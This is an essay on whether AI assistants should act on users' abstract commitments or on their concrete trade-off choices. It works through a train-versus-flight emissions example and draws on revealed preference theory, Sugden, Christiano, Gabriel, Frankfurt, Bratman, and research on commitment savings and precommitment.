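# Should AI Assistants Follow Users' Abstract Commitments or Their Concrete Trade-off Choices?

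## The conflict between a general goal and its costs

An AI assistant answers a person's questions, gives advice and carries out tasks such as booking a trip or paying a bill. To do this well, it needs some idea of what the person wants, which it gets partly from their abstract commitments and partly from their concrete choices. Abstract commitments are goals or principles that a person endorses in general terms, usually without naming what they would give up for them. Concrete choices are decisions between specific options whose costs and benefits the person can see.

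People's particular choices often conflict with their general goals. Someone who wants to save for a house may pay more for a better phone, and someone who wants to eat less meat may order a burger. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers have studied such conflicts for decades, mostly to find out how to measure what people want. Developers of AI assistants also have to decide what the assistant should recommend or buy. It can follow the general goal, the particular choice, what the person would want under better conditions, or an answer it works out with the person. Choosing among these is hard, partly because the same behaviour can have different causes and many apparent contradictions are not real ones.

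### A train that costs €80 more

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they want to cut their travel emissions. A few weeks later they need to get to another city, and the assistant finds a flight and a train. The train would save 0.2 tonnes of CO2 but costs €80 more and takes five hours longer. The user books the flight.

These are ordinary numbers. Greenpeace's *Flying Cheap, Paying Dear* (2025), a campaign group's comparison of European fares, found the train cheaper on most of the days checked for only 43 of 109 cross-border routes. On the worst route, Barcelona to London, a flight cost €14.99 and a train €389 on the same day. The UK Department for Transport's *Journey emissions comparisons* (2024) gives figures that add up to about 176 kg of carbon per passenger for flying from London to Glasgow and 28 kg for the train. That is a saving of about 0.15 tonnes, so 0.2 tonnes fits a somewhat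 longer trip.

What does the booking imply? A trade-off price is the most a person would give up of one good for one unit of another, here euros for a tonne of CO2 avoided. Call it $p$, and let $h$ be what an hour of the user's time is worth to them in euros. The train offers 0.2 tonnes for €80 and five hours. If the user knew the figures and cared about nothing else in the comparison, then turning the train down means

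$$0.2\,p < 80 + 5h, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 400 + 25h.$$

With time free, the user's price is below €400 a tonne. With an hour worth €10, it is below €650.

A user who had said beforehand that they would pay €1,000 a tonne contradicted themselves by turning down the train, because the saving was worth €200 to them and the train would have cost €130 in total, with their time valued at €10 an hour. For a user who had said €100 a tonne, the saving was worth only €20, so taking the train would have been the inconsistent choice. A user who had said only that they wanted to cut their emissions can't have contradicted themselves, because that wish is compatible with any price above zero. This last kind of user is probably the most common.

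Even the €1,000 case depends on an assumption about the value of the user's time. In *Values of Time, Reliability and Comfort in the Netherlands 2022*, Kouwenhoven, Muller and colleagues (2023) asked thousands of Dutch travellers to choose between hypothetical trips that differed in duration and cost. An hour was worth €10.19 on average for motorised travel over land, which is the source of a figure like €10, and €53.80 for private trips by air. The ceiling on the user's price reaches €1,000 once an hour is worth €24, and at €53.80 it is €1,745, so such a traveller could book the flight without breaking their commitment. The carbon figure is also uncertain, because much of the London–Glasgow total comes from the warming effects of burning fuel at high altitude, which the Department for Transport describes as very uncertain. A user who believes that the train saves only 0.1 tonnes has a ceiling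 of €1,300, even at €10 an hour. Before accusing its user of inconsistency, or quietly acting on that judgement, an assistant would need to know how the user values their time and how much carbon they think the train saves, and usually it would be guessing.

There is better evidence of a real gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay, though for groups and not for individuals. *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a large German online supermarket offered to let shoppers offset the 2.4 kg of CO2 from a delivery for 24 cents. Rodemeier varied the price and the amount of carbon, and estimated that shoppers would pay at most €16 a tonne for the carbon itself. In a later survey, customers of the same shop said they would pay 57 cents to offset 2.4 kg, or about €238 a tonne. The stakes were tiny, and because the survey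 was anonymous, its answers can't be matched to individual shoppers' purchases. Still, a gap of about fifteen times seems too large to explain only by who answered the survey.

Other well-known gaps are weaker evidence than they look. *Willingness-to-pay for carbon dioxide offsets* (Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2022) put airline customers' average voluntary payment at around €1 a tonne, as Skift (2022) reported, when the European carbon price had passed €90, but those customers had not promised to pay that price. In a European Commission survey that Dutch News (2023) covered, 63% of EU citizens said they were personally taking climate action and 11% said they considered the climate when planning holidays and long journeys. These answers are compatible, because someone who flies to Greece on holiday may still have taken climate action by insulating their house.

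### Free speech in general and on television

The same caution applies to an older example from political science. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) cites two results from Herbert McClosky and Alida Brill's large survey of American attitudes to civil liberties, published in 1983. In the survey, 89% of respondents favoured free speech for all "no matter what their views might be", but 29% thought groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan should be able to put their views on public television. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60% accepted the principle but not this application of it.

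Baron and Leshner themselves doubt that this is a true conflict. A person can believe that everyone may speak and that nobody is entitled to a particular platform, as long as some other outlet remains open. Hochschild (1986) goes further in *Dimensions of Liberal Self-Satisfaction*, a review of McClosky and Brill's book. Respondents mostly picked one of two endings to a sentence, or "neither", or "undecided", and nobody asked them why. This format can show that a person's answers don't fit the researchers' idea of a consistent position, but not that the person lacks one. They may rank another value above liberty in this case, or mean something else by "liberty". Hochschild also points out that a principle can burden some people more than others. For example, protecting the rights of criminal suspects is harder on people in high-crime neighbourhoods than on people in quiet suburbs. Similarly,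 five extra hours on a train are harder on a parent with a child to collect than on a student on holiday.

General commitments can still influence concrete choices. Gibson and Bingham (1983), in *Elite tolerance of nazi rights*, surveyed members and leaders of two American advocacy groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and Common Cause, about a real dispute over whether Nazis could demonstrate in Skokie, Illinois. Abstract commitments to democratic norms played a very significant part in shaping respondents' opinions on the dispute. Their principles may have held up better because people who join a civil-liberties organisation have probably encountered hard cases before being surveyed.

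Requests to AI systems are vague in the same way. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 people's descriptions of how a language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some of those people wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. "Cut the emissions from my travel" could similarly mean taking fewer trips, driving less, or flying as before and paying for offsets. The assistant can't tell whether a given booking conflicts with the goal until it knows which of these the user means.

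### Stated, revealed and idealized preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what observers infer a person wants from their choices. This inference needs assumptions about what the person knew. If the booking page had left out the emissions figures, observers could not have inferred from the flight how much the user would pay to avoid a tonne of emissions.

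Stated preferences can be concrete as well as abstract. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of whether language models decide in line with the principles they state, roughly equates stated with abstract and revealed with concrete. But the €238 a tonne from the supermarket survey is a stated preference, and quite a specific one. The Dutch values of time come from choices between particular trips, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues class as stated preferences because nobody took the trips or paid for them.

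An idealized preference is what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as full information or calm reflection. Baron and Leshner describe values similarly, as what people endorse after thinking. They add that someone who learns they have acted against a value may regret the act and keep the value, so values can't be inferred from behaviour alone. But nobody observes an idealized preference directly, and it may depend on which conditions one specifies. For example, full information about the emissions might make the user more inclined to take the train, but full information about what the fourth of those five extra hours feels like might reverse that.

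### Six ways to arrive at the same booking

Any of these explanations, or several at once, could explain why a user advocates low-emission travel and then books a flight.

1. The cost was unknown when the user endorsed the goal. Perhaps they pictured a train that was a little slower and about as cheap. Baron and Leshner suspect that people often agree to sweeping claims, for instance that no benefit could justify destroying a pristine rainforest, without stopping to think of a benefit such as a cure for malaria. Some of their subjects dropped a protected value, one they had said should never be traded for any benefit, after trying to think of exceptions.

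2. The goal was one among several. The user also wants to stay within a budget and to arrive in time for dinner with their mother. They never said that emissions came first, and nothing has gone wrong.

3. The user gave in to temptation, or wasn't paying attention. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which divides preferences into layers running from momentary wants up to abstract values, points to research on present bias: people give too much weight to immediate gratification even when it works against their own longer-term goals. Inattention is a duller failing and may be as common. In Rodemeier's experiment, shoppers bought no more offsets when each one covered four times as much carbon. When the estimate drew on shoppers who had seen different versions of the offer on different visits, and so had something to compare, it rose from about zero to €13 a tonne.

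4. The user wanted to look good. Stated preferences, as *Alignment Revisited* notes, tend to lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers. Choices aren't immune either. Rodemeier's buyers got a "warm glow" worth about 86 cents from each offset, however much carbon it covered, so some of what looks like a price for carbon is a price for feeling decent.

5. The question shaped the answer. An elicitation method is the way someone asks for or observes a preference, such as choosing, pricing, rating or stating a rule. Small changes in presentation can matter a good deal: when the supermarket told shoppers that it was paying part of the cost of the offset, their estimated price went from zero to €16 a tonne. In a preference reversal the method or the description even changes which of two options a person ranks higher. A screen that led with the carbon saving and put the surcharge in small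 type might have sold the train.

6. The user changed their mind. Between the statement and the booking they may have lost a job, or read an argument that individual flights hardly matter, and been convinced. The earlier statement is then out of date.

The booking looks identical in all six cases, but the sensible response differs. The user's statement is a poor guide to what they want if they endorsed the goal without knowing the price, and their choice is a poor guide if they were tired and clicked on the first result. If the goal was one of several, both are sound and there is nothing to correct. Developers commonly train assistants on data in which people compare two answers and pick the better one. These data don't help much here, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that such comparisons leave out both the reason for a preference and its strength.

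### Advising, acting and remembering

The harm from a wrong guess depends on the assistant's job. When the assistant only advises, the user still decides. If it gives more weight to the general goal, it may list the train first or mention the 0.2 tonnes, and a user who doesn't care can scroll down. Leaving an option out is a more serious mistake. If the assistant stops showing trains because the user refused one in March, the user loses a chance to choose differently.

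An assistant that buys the ticket for the user has no such check, because the user never faces the concrete choice that would have shown how much they would pay to avoid the emissions. The assistant may spend €80 and five hours that the user would rather have kept, or emit 0.2 tonnes of CO2 that the user would have paid to avoid. Unless it asks, it has to infer the amount from other information. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tests two sources, the person's written instructions and a record of their past choices, in an experiment on AI agents that decide for people.

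If an assistant remembers a mistaken preference, it can repeat the error on every later trip. Over ten such trips, choosing the lower-emission option would add €800 and fifty hours of travel and save two tonnes of emissions. A stored note that the user "wants to cut travel emissions" may remain after they stop wanting to, and a note that they "prefer flights" may turn a choice made in one bad week into a standing rule. *Constructive Alignment* criticises AI research for assuming that preferences are stable and that choices merely reveal them. An assistant that keeps such notes for months without revisiting them relies on the same assumption.

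But a long record of bookings can narrow the estimate of a user's carbon price more than a single booking can. A user who flies once to a funeral may still put a very high price on carbon. If they also refuse a train that costs €10 more and takes no longer, the same arithmetic puts their price below €50 a tonne. The reason for their choices may still be unclear, since a run of temptations and a settled change of mind can produce the same list of flights.

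## The case for following the user's concrete choice

When an assistant can't tell why a user who wanted to cut their emissions has booked a flight, the simplest policy is to go by the booking. The user stated their goal in the abstract, but they chose the flight knowing that €80 and five hours were at stake. They are also the one who would pay the fare and sit on the train. The assistant has only a few messages and some old bookings to go on, and may not know about the dinner with their mother. If it books the train anyway because the user "really" wants low emissions, it assumes it knows what they want better than they do.

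Overriding or steering someone's choice for their own good is paternalism. In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, Robert Sugden (2018) sums up the moral objection as "Don't treat me as a child" and quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for using power over them. This objection holds even if the user chooses badly. So there are two separate arguments for following the user's choice. One is that it is good evidence of what they want, and the other is that they have the authority to make it. Their authority is reason enough for an assistant to let them choose, but an assistant that chooses for them also needs evidence of what they want, because it has to predict a choice they haven't made.

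### Revealed preference theory

Economists built a theory on the idea that choices are evidence of preferences. *Rational Fools* (1977), by Amartya Sen, explains that in this theory someone who chooses x and rejects y has "revealed" a preference for x over y. Economists then give x a higher number than y and call these numbers utility. One set of numbers can represent all of a person's choices only if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Their preferences must also be transitive, so that if they like the train at least as much as the coach, and the coach at least as much as the flight, they like the train at least as much as the flight. Last month's choices are a guide to next month's only if preferences are fairly stable. The ceiling of €400 + 25h on the user's carbon price came from the same kind of reasoning.

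The theory needs no assumption about motives. Sen points out that an egoist and a "raving altruist" will both appear to be maximising their own utility if they choose consistently. If someone picks x over y and then promptly picks y over x, the theorist has to conclude that they are inconsistent or that their preferences are changing. The longer the gap between the choices, the harder it is to tell which.

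Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, reports that people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about 25% of the time. He also discusses an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked subjects the lowest payment they would accept to listen to an annoying noise. Subjects first considered a hypothetical payment made up from the first three digits of their social security number, and those with numbers above the median then asked for 60% more. No single answer looks like a mistake, since neither a high price nor a low one is foolish in itself, but the subjects may have had no settled price for the experimenters to discover.

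### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Sugden accepts this evidence and still thinks that people should get what they choose. Under his opportunity criterion, it is in people's interest to be able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they face a choice, even if those preferences are inconsistent. He gives the example of going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and buying a cold, sweet drink, although he normally dislikes sweet drinks and wouldn't have bought it if it had been on a lower shelf. On reflection, he wants to be free to act on such unstable preferences.

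The harder case is a person whose inconsistency costs them money. Sugden imagines Joe, who can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. The ticket is worth more than £11 to Joe when he is unhappy, because he likes risk then, and less than £9 when he is happy. If he buys in a bad mood and sells in a good one, he loses £2. A standard analysis splits Joe into two selves and adds up their welfare. Whatever weights it gives the selves, Joe does at least as well if someone takes away his chance to buy or to sell.

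Sugden ranks the opportunities instead. Let $x$ be keeping the money, $y$ buying and then selling, and $z$ buying and keeping the ticket. Write $w \succeq^* v$ if Joe would rank $w$ at least as high as $v$ in any mood he might be in. Then $x$ beats $y$, but neither $x$ nor $y$ beats $z$ or loses to it, because that depends on his mood. For two sets of options $R$ and $S$, Sugden's rule is

$$R \succeq^* S \iff \text{for every } v \in S \text{ there is a } w \in R \text{ with } w \succeq^* v.$$

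Once Joe owns the ticket, $\{y, z\}$ is strictly better than $\{z\}$, since a happy Joe would want to sell. Applying the same rule to the earlier decision makes the full problem $\{\{x\},\{y,z\}\}$ strictly better than either restricted version, $\{\{x\},\{z\}\}$ or $\{\{x\}\}$. The person who persists through both moods wanted to buy and bought, then wanted to sell and sold.

Sugden claims only that people can coherently value the freedom to lose £2. This doesn't prove that Joe is better off with that freedom, because the rule assumes the point in dispute, that an option is valuable if Joe might want it at the time. An assistant's version of Joe is a user who buys a train ticket on Monday, then pays a €15 fee on Thursday to cancel it and fly. On Sugden's view, the assistant should process the cancellation.

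Sugden acknowledges that the rule also implies that a chance to restrict your own later choices is worth nothing. This is awkward because people do ask for such restrictions. A user might tell an assistant, "Don't let me book flights under 600 km." In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to a critic, Sugden accepts that some people want outside constraints, for example against a passing urge for something addictive, and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he maintains that these cases are exceptional. That seems right for people buying cold drinks, but people who announce a goal to an assistant are probably more likely than most shoppers to want help keeping to it. Holding them to it at their own request also wouldn't be a core case of paternalism, because in the core cases Sugden describes, the guardian is uninvited.

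Sugden wrote about markets and public policy, and some of his argument weakens when the user reaches the market through a single assistant. In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, he plans on Friday to tidy his garden on Saturday, but wakes to sunshine and drives to the beach. He orders a crab sandwich at a café whose owner has bought extra crab because she expected people to come on impulse. Behavioural economists would say that she served the "Doer", who acts in the moment, and ignored the "Planner", who had planned otherwise the day before. But she only had the crab ready, and he chose to order the sandwich. An assistant that keeps both the train and the flight on offer is like the café owner, but one that predicts the impulse and buys the flight has made the choice for the user, which the opportunity criterion does not justify.

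*The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) models traders who profit from inconsistent consumers and finds that the overall effect can be benign when the traders compete. Users lack the protection of competition when they have a single assistant that decides what appears on the screen and in what order.

### Christiano's narrow value learning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a related position by asking what an AI system could reliably learn. His essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital, describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious system learns what a person wants over the very long term, and may pursue goals quite different from theirs over months or years if it predicts that those goals will serve their deeper aims better. A narrow system learns what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing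 anyone. It may correct errors the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with others to serve their long-term values.

Christiano thinks the narrow task is much more tractable. The ambitious one depends on questions that people answer inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that a person's wants always form a unified whole. Asking the person which of their preferences should take priority may not help. The forum post *Humans are not agents* describes someone whose short-term preferences add up to living forever but whose long-term preference is to die after a century. Their view of which should take priority may be half-formed, and an assistant that schedules their meetings could shape it by choosing which philosopher they talk to.

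A second essay, *Act based agents*, argues that systems built around short-term wishes also tolerate more error. Even a rough model of what people want is enough to produce behaviour like "ask the user what to do, and don't manipulate them", and the user can then correct the rest. But such a system has only as much foresight as its user. If the user hasn't noticed that ten short flights add up to two tonnes of CO2, the assistant won't account for that when planning their year.

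Christiano supports following the concrete choice only up to a point. He admits that he can't say exactly where "narrow" preferences end, and gives the example of a chess player who has preferences about the next move, winning the game and living a fulfilling life. "Get me there by dinner" is a narrow wish, but "cut my travel emissions this year" is somewhere in between. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, another forum post, interprets his proposal as serving what a person would want in the near term after thinking about it for a long time. On that reading, an assistant might depart from a booking that a tired user made in ten seconds.

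### Sen on what a choice leaves out

Sen argues that revealed preference theory assumes too little, because there are other ways to learn what people want, such as talking to them, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes the passage that gave *Rational Fools* its title, about a person whose single ranking has to represent their interests, welfare, idea of what they should do and actual behaviour. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

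His own distinction is between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, because you feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act, that is commitment. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog essay, explains, commitment drives a wedge between what people choose and what is good for them. (Sen's word covers actions at some cost to oneself, and not only the general statements that make up an abstract commitment.)

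Suppose two users take the train. One loves trains, and the other hates them but thinks flying is wrong. An assistant that has seen only their bookings would treat them alike. If a coach with the same emissions then becomes available at half the fare, the user who hates trains would probably switch, but the one who loves them might not.

A defender of concrete choices can reply that the motive doesn't matter while the user is choosing. The second user's decision to take the train already reflects whatever weight they give to principle, and the assistant shouldn't try to separate that out. I can't fault a policy of booking what someone picks just because their reasons were mixed.

 

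But motives do matter when the assistant has to predict what the user would choose on a new trip. In that case, Sen's first point implies that the assistant should ask the user why they take the train.

### Gabriel's objections

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have advantages as a target for AI, since a system can observe the data it needs and respond in real time. But many different sets of goals fit any given behaviour, and choices give reliable information only about situations that people actually meet. A hundred ordinary travel bookings, for example, reveal little about what a user would pay to get home in an emergency.

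Gabriel also doubts that revealed preferences have much moral authority, because people want things that harm them when they don't know the effects, are addicted or give far too little weight to the future. A defender can separate these cases. If the user doesn't know the effects, the assistant can explain them and then let the user choose. If the user disowns an addiction, Sugden's exception for self-constraint applies. The difficult case is a user who knows the risks, doesn't disown the preference and still chooses badly. A defender has to accept that following this choice leaves the user worse off, because overriding it would treat an adult as a child.

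People also have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. The defender can agree with Gabriel about these, since Mill's principle doesn't protect harm to others. Harm to others is also relevant to the flight, because its emissions affect everyone, not just the user. But that is a reason to discourage flying in general, for instance with a tax that every passenger pays. An assistant that booked trains only for users who had said they cared about emissions would be penalising them for saying so.

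Gabriel's third objection is that people adapt to deprivation. Someone who has never had much money may keep choosing the overnight coach after getting a better job, because they feel that comfortable travel isn't meant for them. The assistant can show them other options, though that may not be enough. But low expectations also affect the goals people state, so this objection gives no particular reason to prefer the abstract commitment.

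### Errors that don't average out

Developers who train AI systems on human choices usually allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right).$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they pick the best option more reliably. The odds of choosing the flight over the train are $\exp(\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the flight's expected utility minus the train's. If a user flies on three of four comparable trips, the odds are 3 to 1 and $\beta\,\Delta$ is about 1.1.

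The model treats mistakes as noise, so they should cancel out over many choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many human errors are systematic. People respond to framing, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and misjudge small probabilities. If a booking site always lists trains last and the user tends to take the first acceptable result, the model will infer that they dislike trains, and every further booking will strengthen that inference. Adding known biases to the model helps only if developers have thought of the right ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that, even with a preference for simpler explanations, behaviour can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get what they want least.

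The best reply is that an assistant should draw weaker conclusions from choices. It can reorder the results and see whether the user still flies, or ask them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learning from choices in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. Most travellers weigh money against time, but it is less clear that they weigh either against carbon, and some would refuse to put a price on it. These limits are no objection to letting the user pick from a fair list, because that requires no model of their utility.

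### The train, and a record that disagrees with itself

On this view, the assistant should show the train and the flight with their prices, durations and emissions, and book the flight if the user picks it. It can mention the earlier goal once, since the user may have forgotten it. It shouldn't ask them to justify the choice, and it should still list trains next time.

If the user has told the assistant to book without asking, it has to rely on their record. Suppose they turned down the €80 train in May, but in March took one that cost €30 more than the flight, was two hours slower and also saved 0.2 tonnes. If an hour is worth €10 to them, the March trip puts their carbon price above €250 a tonne, and the May refusal puts it below €650. Any price in that range explains both choices, even though they look contradictory in a list of bookings.

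In June they refuse a train that costs €10 more, takes one hour longer and saves the same 0.2 tonnes. That puts their price below €100 a tonne. No positive value of their time makes the two choices consistent, because if an hour is worth €h, the March choice implies a price above 150 + 10h and the June choice implies one below 50 + 5h. Either something else differed between the trips, the user changed their mind, or one of the bookings was a mistake.

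Slips may be common. If reversals in the laboratory are pure noise, a reversal rate of 25% would mean that people pick their favoured option about 85% of the time. The assistant can't tell from three bookings which one was a slip. It makes sense to follow the latest choice if the user's tastes have changed and to average the choices if they haven't, but revealed preference theory gives no way to tell whether they have. Sugden would say that the user has nothing to reconcile, because all three choices were theirs to make. That is a good answer for a user who is about to choose again, so the assistant should let them decide on the July booking, even though they told it not to ask. If it can't reach them in time, it can follow the choice they made on the most similar trip and buy a ticket that they can cancel.

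## The case for holding to the user's abstract commitment

A user who wants to cut their emissions but decides how to travel one trip at a time may end up flying all year. Each flight is easy to defend, because taking the train costs more and saves only 0.2 tonnes. But the user can only cut their emissions by choosing differently on trips like these. Defenders of the abstract commitment argue that people commit to general goals because they expect such costs and don't want to reconsider the goal each time. An assistant that drops the goal the first time it costs more is as unhelpful as someone who promises to help a friend stop smoking and then hands over a cigarette on request.

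Defenders of this view accept that the user really wants the flight when they book it, but deny that this settles what the assistant should do. Several philosophers have tried to explain why some of a person's wants should count for more than others.

### Second-order volitions, plans and values

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes desires to do something, such as take a drug, from desires about one's own desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online summary, gives the example of a psychologist who treats addicts and might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting to take it. Her desire to feel the craving is a second-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An addict who takes the drug but wishes the craving didn't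 move him has a second-order volition, and Frankfurt thinks such an addict acts against his own will.

A user who says "I don't want to be someone who flies whenever it's cheaper" has a second-order volition too. Their booking shows which desire they acted on, but not which one they want to act on. In some experiments, people who notice that a choice conflicts with their rule change the choice to fit it. Most stated goals are less explicit, though. "I want to cut my travel emissions" may express an ordinary desire, with no more authority than the desire to keep €80. Gary Watson, another philosopher, also asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire.

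Michael Bratman argues that some attitudes have authority because they organise a person's life over time. People can't think everything through at the moment of acting, so they settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. Someone who plans to visit Glasgow in June can arrange leave and a dinner there only if they can count on going. A plan is therefore useful only if the planner doesn't reopen it without a good reason. Bratman accepts that people shouldn't carry out every plan. When someone is tempted to break a resolution, he asks how they would later look back on their choice. If they would regret giving in and wouldn't regret holding out, they have a reason to keep the resolution, even though they would now rather break it.

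An assistant could apply this test by asking the user, after the first few train journeys, whether they were glad they took the train. They might say no, particularly if it made them late for dinner with their mother.

In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Valerie Tiberius argues that a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil values that suit them over time. Valuing something involves wanting it, having feelings about it and treating it as a reason when making plans. On her account, living by one's values matters much more than satisfying a passing wish, which supports following the abstract commitment. But the values also have to fit together. Being a good son or daughter may matter as much to the user as their emissions do, and an assistant that serves only the value they mentioned could make their life worse.

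### Precommitment

People sometimes go beyond making a resolution and restrict their later choices, which is called precommitment. The standard example is Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives a more ordinary case. A traveller who expects to want to watch a late film may make sure that their hotel room has a television. Another traveller expects the same and for that reason asks for a room without one. Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. People usually want their later preferences to decide what happens, but sometimes they want to frustrate them. A hotel clerk who could predict perfectly that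 both guests would want the film still wouldn't know which room to give them. The policy of acting on predicted choices has the same serious problem, because an assistant that correctly predicts that its user will pick the flight doesn't yet know whether the user wants help in picking it.

According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens*, proposed treating the self that plans ahead as the authentic one. Elster's reason is that one self usually plans and tries to constrain the other, while the other is absorbed in the present. A user who writes a rule in January about flights is planning in this sense, but when the same user books a flight at midnight in June, they probably aren't trying to constrain anyone.

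Schelling is less sure that planners deserve to win. He describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them to stop, although he knows what the hot iron is for, and afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this an easy case, but later noticed that he was judging it in comfort and that Ahab's being grateful afterwards wouldn't prove the sailors right. He makes the same point about people who refuse to get out of bed: "I write only when I am awake." This is also a difficulty for Bratman's test, because a user who looks back in December and approves of the train journeys is no longer making them.

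### Locked savings accounts in the Philippines

Evidence can partly answer whether people want such restrictions and benefit from them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) ran a field experiment with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a random 710 of them a new savings account. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction.

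Even so, 202 clients (28.4%) opened an account. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were almost 16 percentage points more likely to open one, which suggests that some clients wanted protection from their own impatience. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos more among clients offered the account than in a control group. That difference was about 81% of their starting savings, and the average includes clients who turned the account down.

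Some of this could have come from the sales visit. To check, Ashraf and her co-authors had marketers visit a third group and encourage them to save, without offering the new account. Average savings in this group were not statistically significantly different from those of clients offered the account. But a few large savers can distort an average, and clients offered the account were significantly more likely than the third group to increase their savings at all. So the restriction itself probably helped, but it is uncertain how much.

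The account didn't help everyone who chose it. About half of the account holders deposited nothing after the opening payment of 100 pesos. Of the 62 who had picked a target amount, only six reached it within the year. All six then locked their money up again, as did 109 of the 110 clients whose chosen date had passed. Many of the accounts held so little that their owners may not have bothered to empty them, so the renewals may not show that they approved of the commitment.

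*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports clearer evidence of harm from an experiment with 913 people on the same island. Half of them could open an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty for failing that they chose themselves and that went to charity. According to a blog post John wrote under the surname Hofmann, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty once a client fell three deposits behind. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times the increase from an account that only restricted withdrawals. Yet the typical client who signed up lost money, because 55% defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after the account opened, so few of these clients had saved much.

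John's suggested explanation is that clients chose penalties that were too small. Suppose, for example, that when a user comes to book a trip, the carbon saving is worth €100 to them and the train costs them €130 more than flying in money and time. They have told their assistant to give €20 to charity whenever they fly instead. They will still fly, because they are €10 better off even after the penalty, and the commitment will have lost them €20. A penalty of more than €30 would have put them on the train. In John's data, people who seemed more aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign up, but those of them who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. So when a user asks for a restriction, that is good evidence that they want help, but weaker evidence that the restriction they chose will help them.

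Other kinds of commitment have mixed results too. John cites a Philippine trial by Xavier Giné and colleagues in which smokers put money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the rate of quitting by three percentage points, but 66% of the smokers who accepted it failed the test. John points out that failing doesn't prove they were worse off, since people can benefit from trying. J-PAL (2021), an anti-poverty research centre, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings and concluded that no single product suits everyone.

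### Earlier values and dementia

Savers who fail to make a deposit usually still want to save, but in some medical cases an earlier value seems to have disappeared altogether. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from their critical interests, in living a life that is good by their own convictions. He thought that when dementia destroys someone's sense of their life as a whole, others should be guided by the convictions the person held before, even if those conflict with what the person seems to want now.

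Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replies that a patient's interests depend on what they can still experience and care about. She thinks protecting privacy does nothing for someone who no longer has any sense of it, even if it once mattered a great deal to them. She also points out that healthy people may base their instructions on wrong predictions of what living with dementia will be like.

The philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall takes a position between them. He imagines a woman who always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family and who now, with advanced dementia, happily gives them to neighbours. Franklin-Hall argues that her old value still counts unless she has revised it. If she can still understand why she held it, she is answerable for dropping it, and her new view replaces the old one. If the disease has taken away that understanding, she hasn't changed her mind, and whoever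 decides for her has to weigh the old value against her present pleasure in giving. By contrast, a confirmed bachelor who comes to love family life has revised his values, because he can still see what appealed to him about living alone, and nobody should hold him to the old ones.

The user who books a flight is much more like the bachelor. They understand why they wanted to cut their emissions, so if they have given up the goal, the assistant has no right to enforce it. The dementia cases therefore support the abstract commitment less than its defenders might hope. But booking one flight may not mean the user has given up the goal.

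In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) discusses Ulysses contracts, in which one person asks another to hold them to their present intentions and ignore any later attempt to back out. He argues that people have the authority to make such a contract only if, when they try to back out, their original request still expresses their values better than their refusal does. On this account, the assistant needs to find out whether the user still stands by the goal, and it doesn't matter which statement came first.

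### A goal without a price

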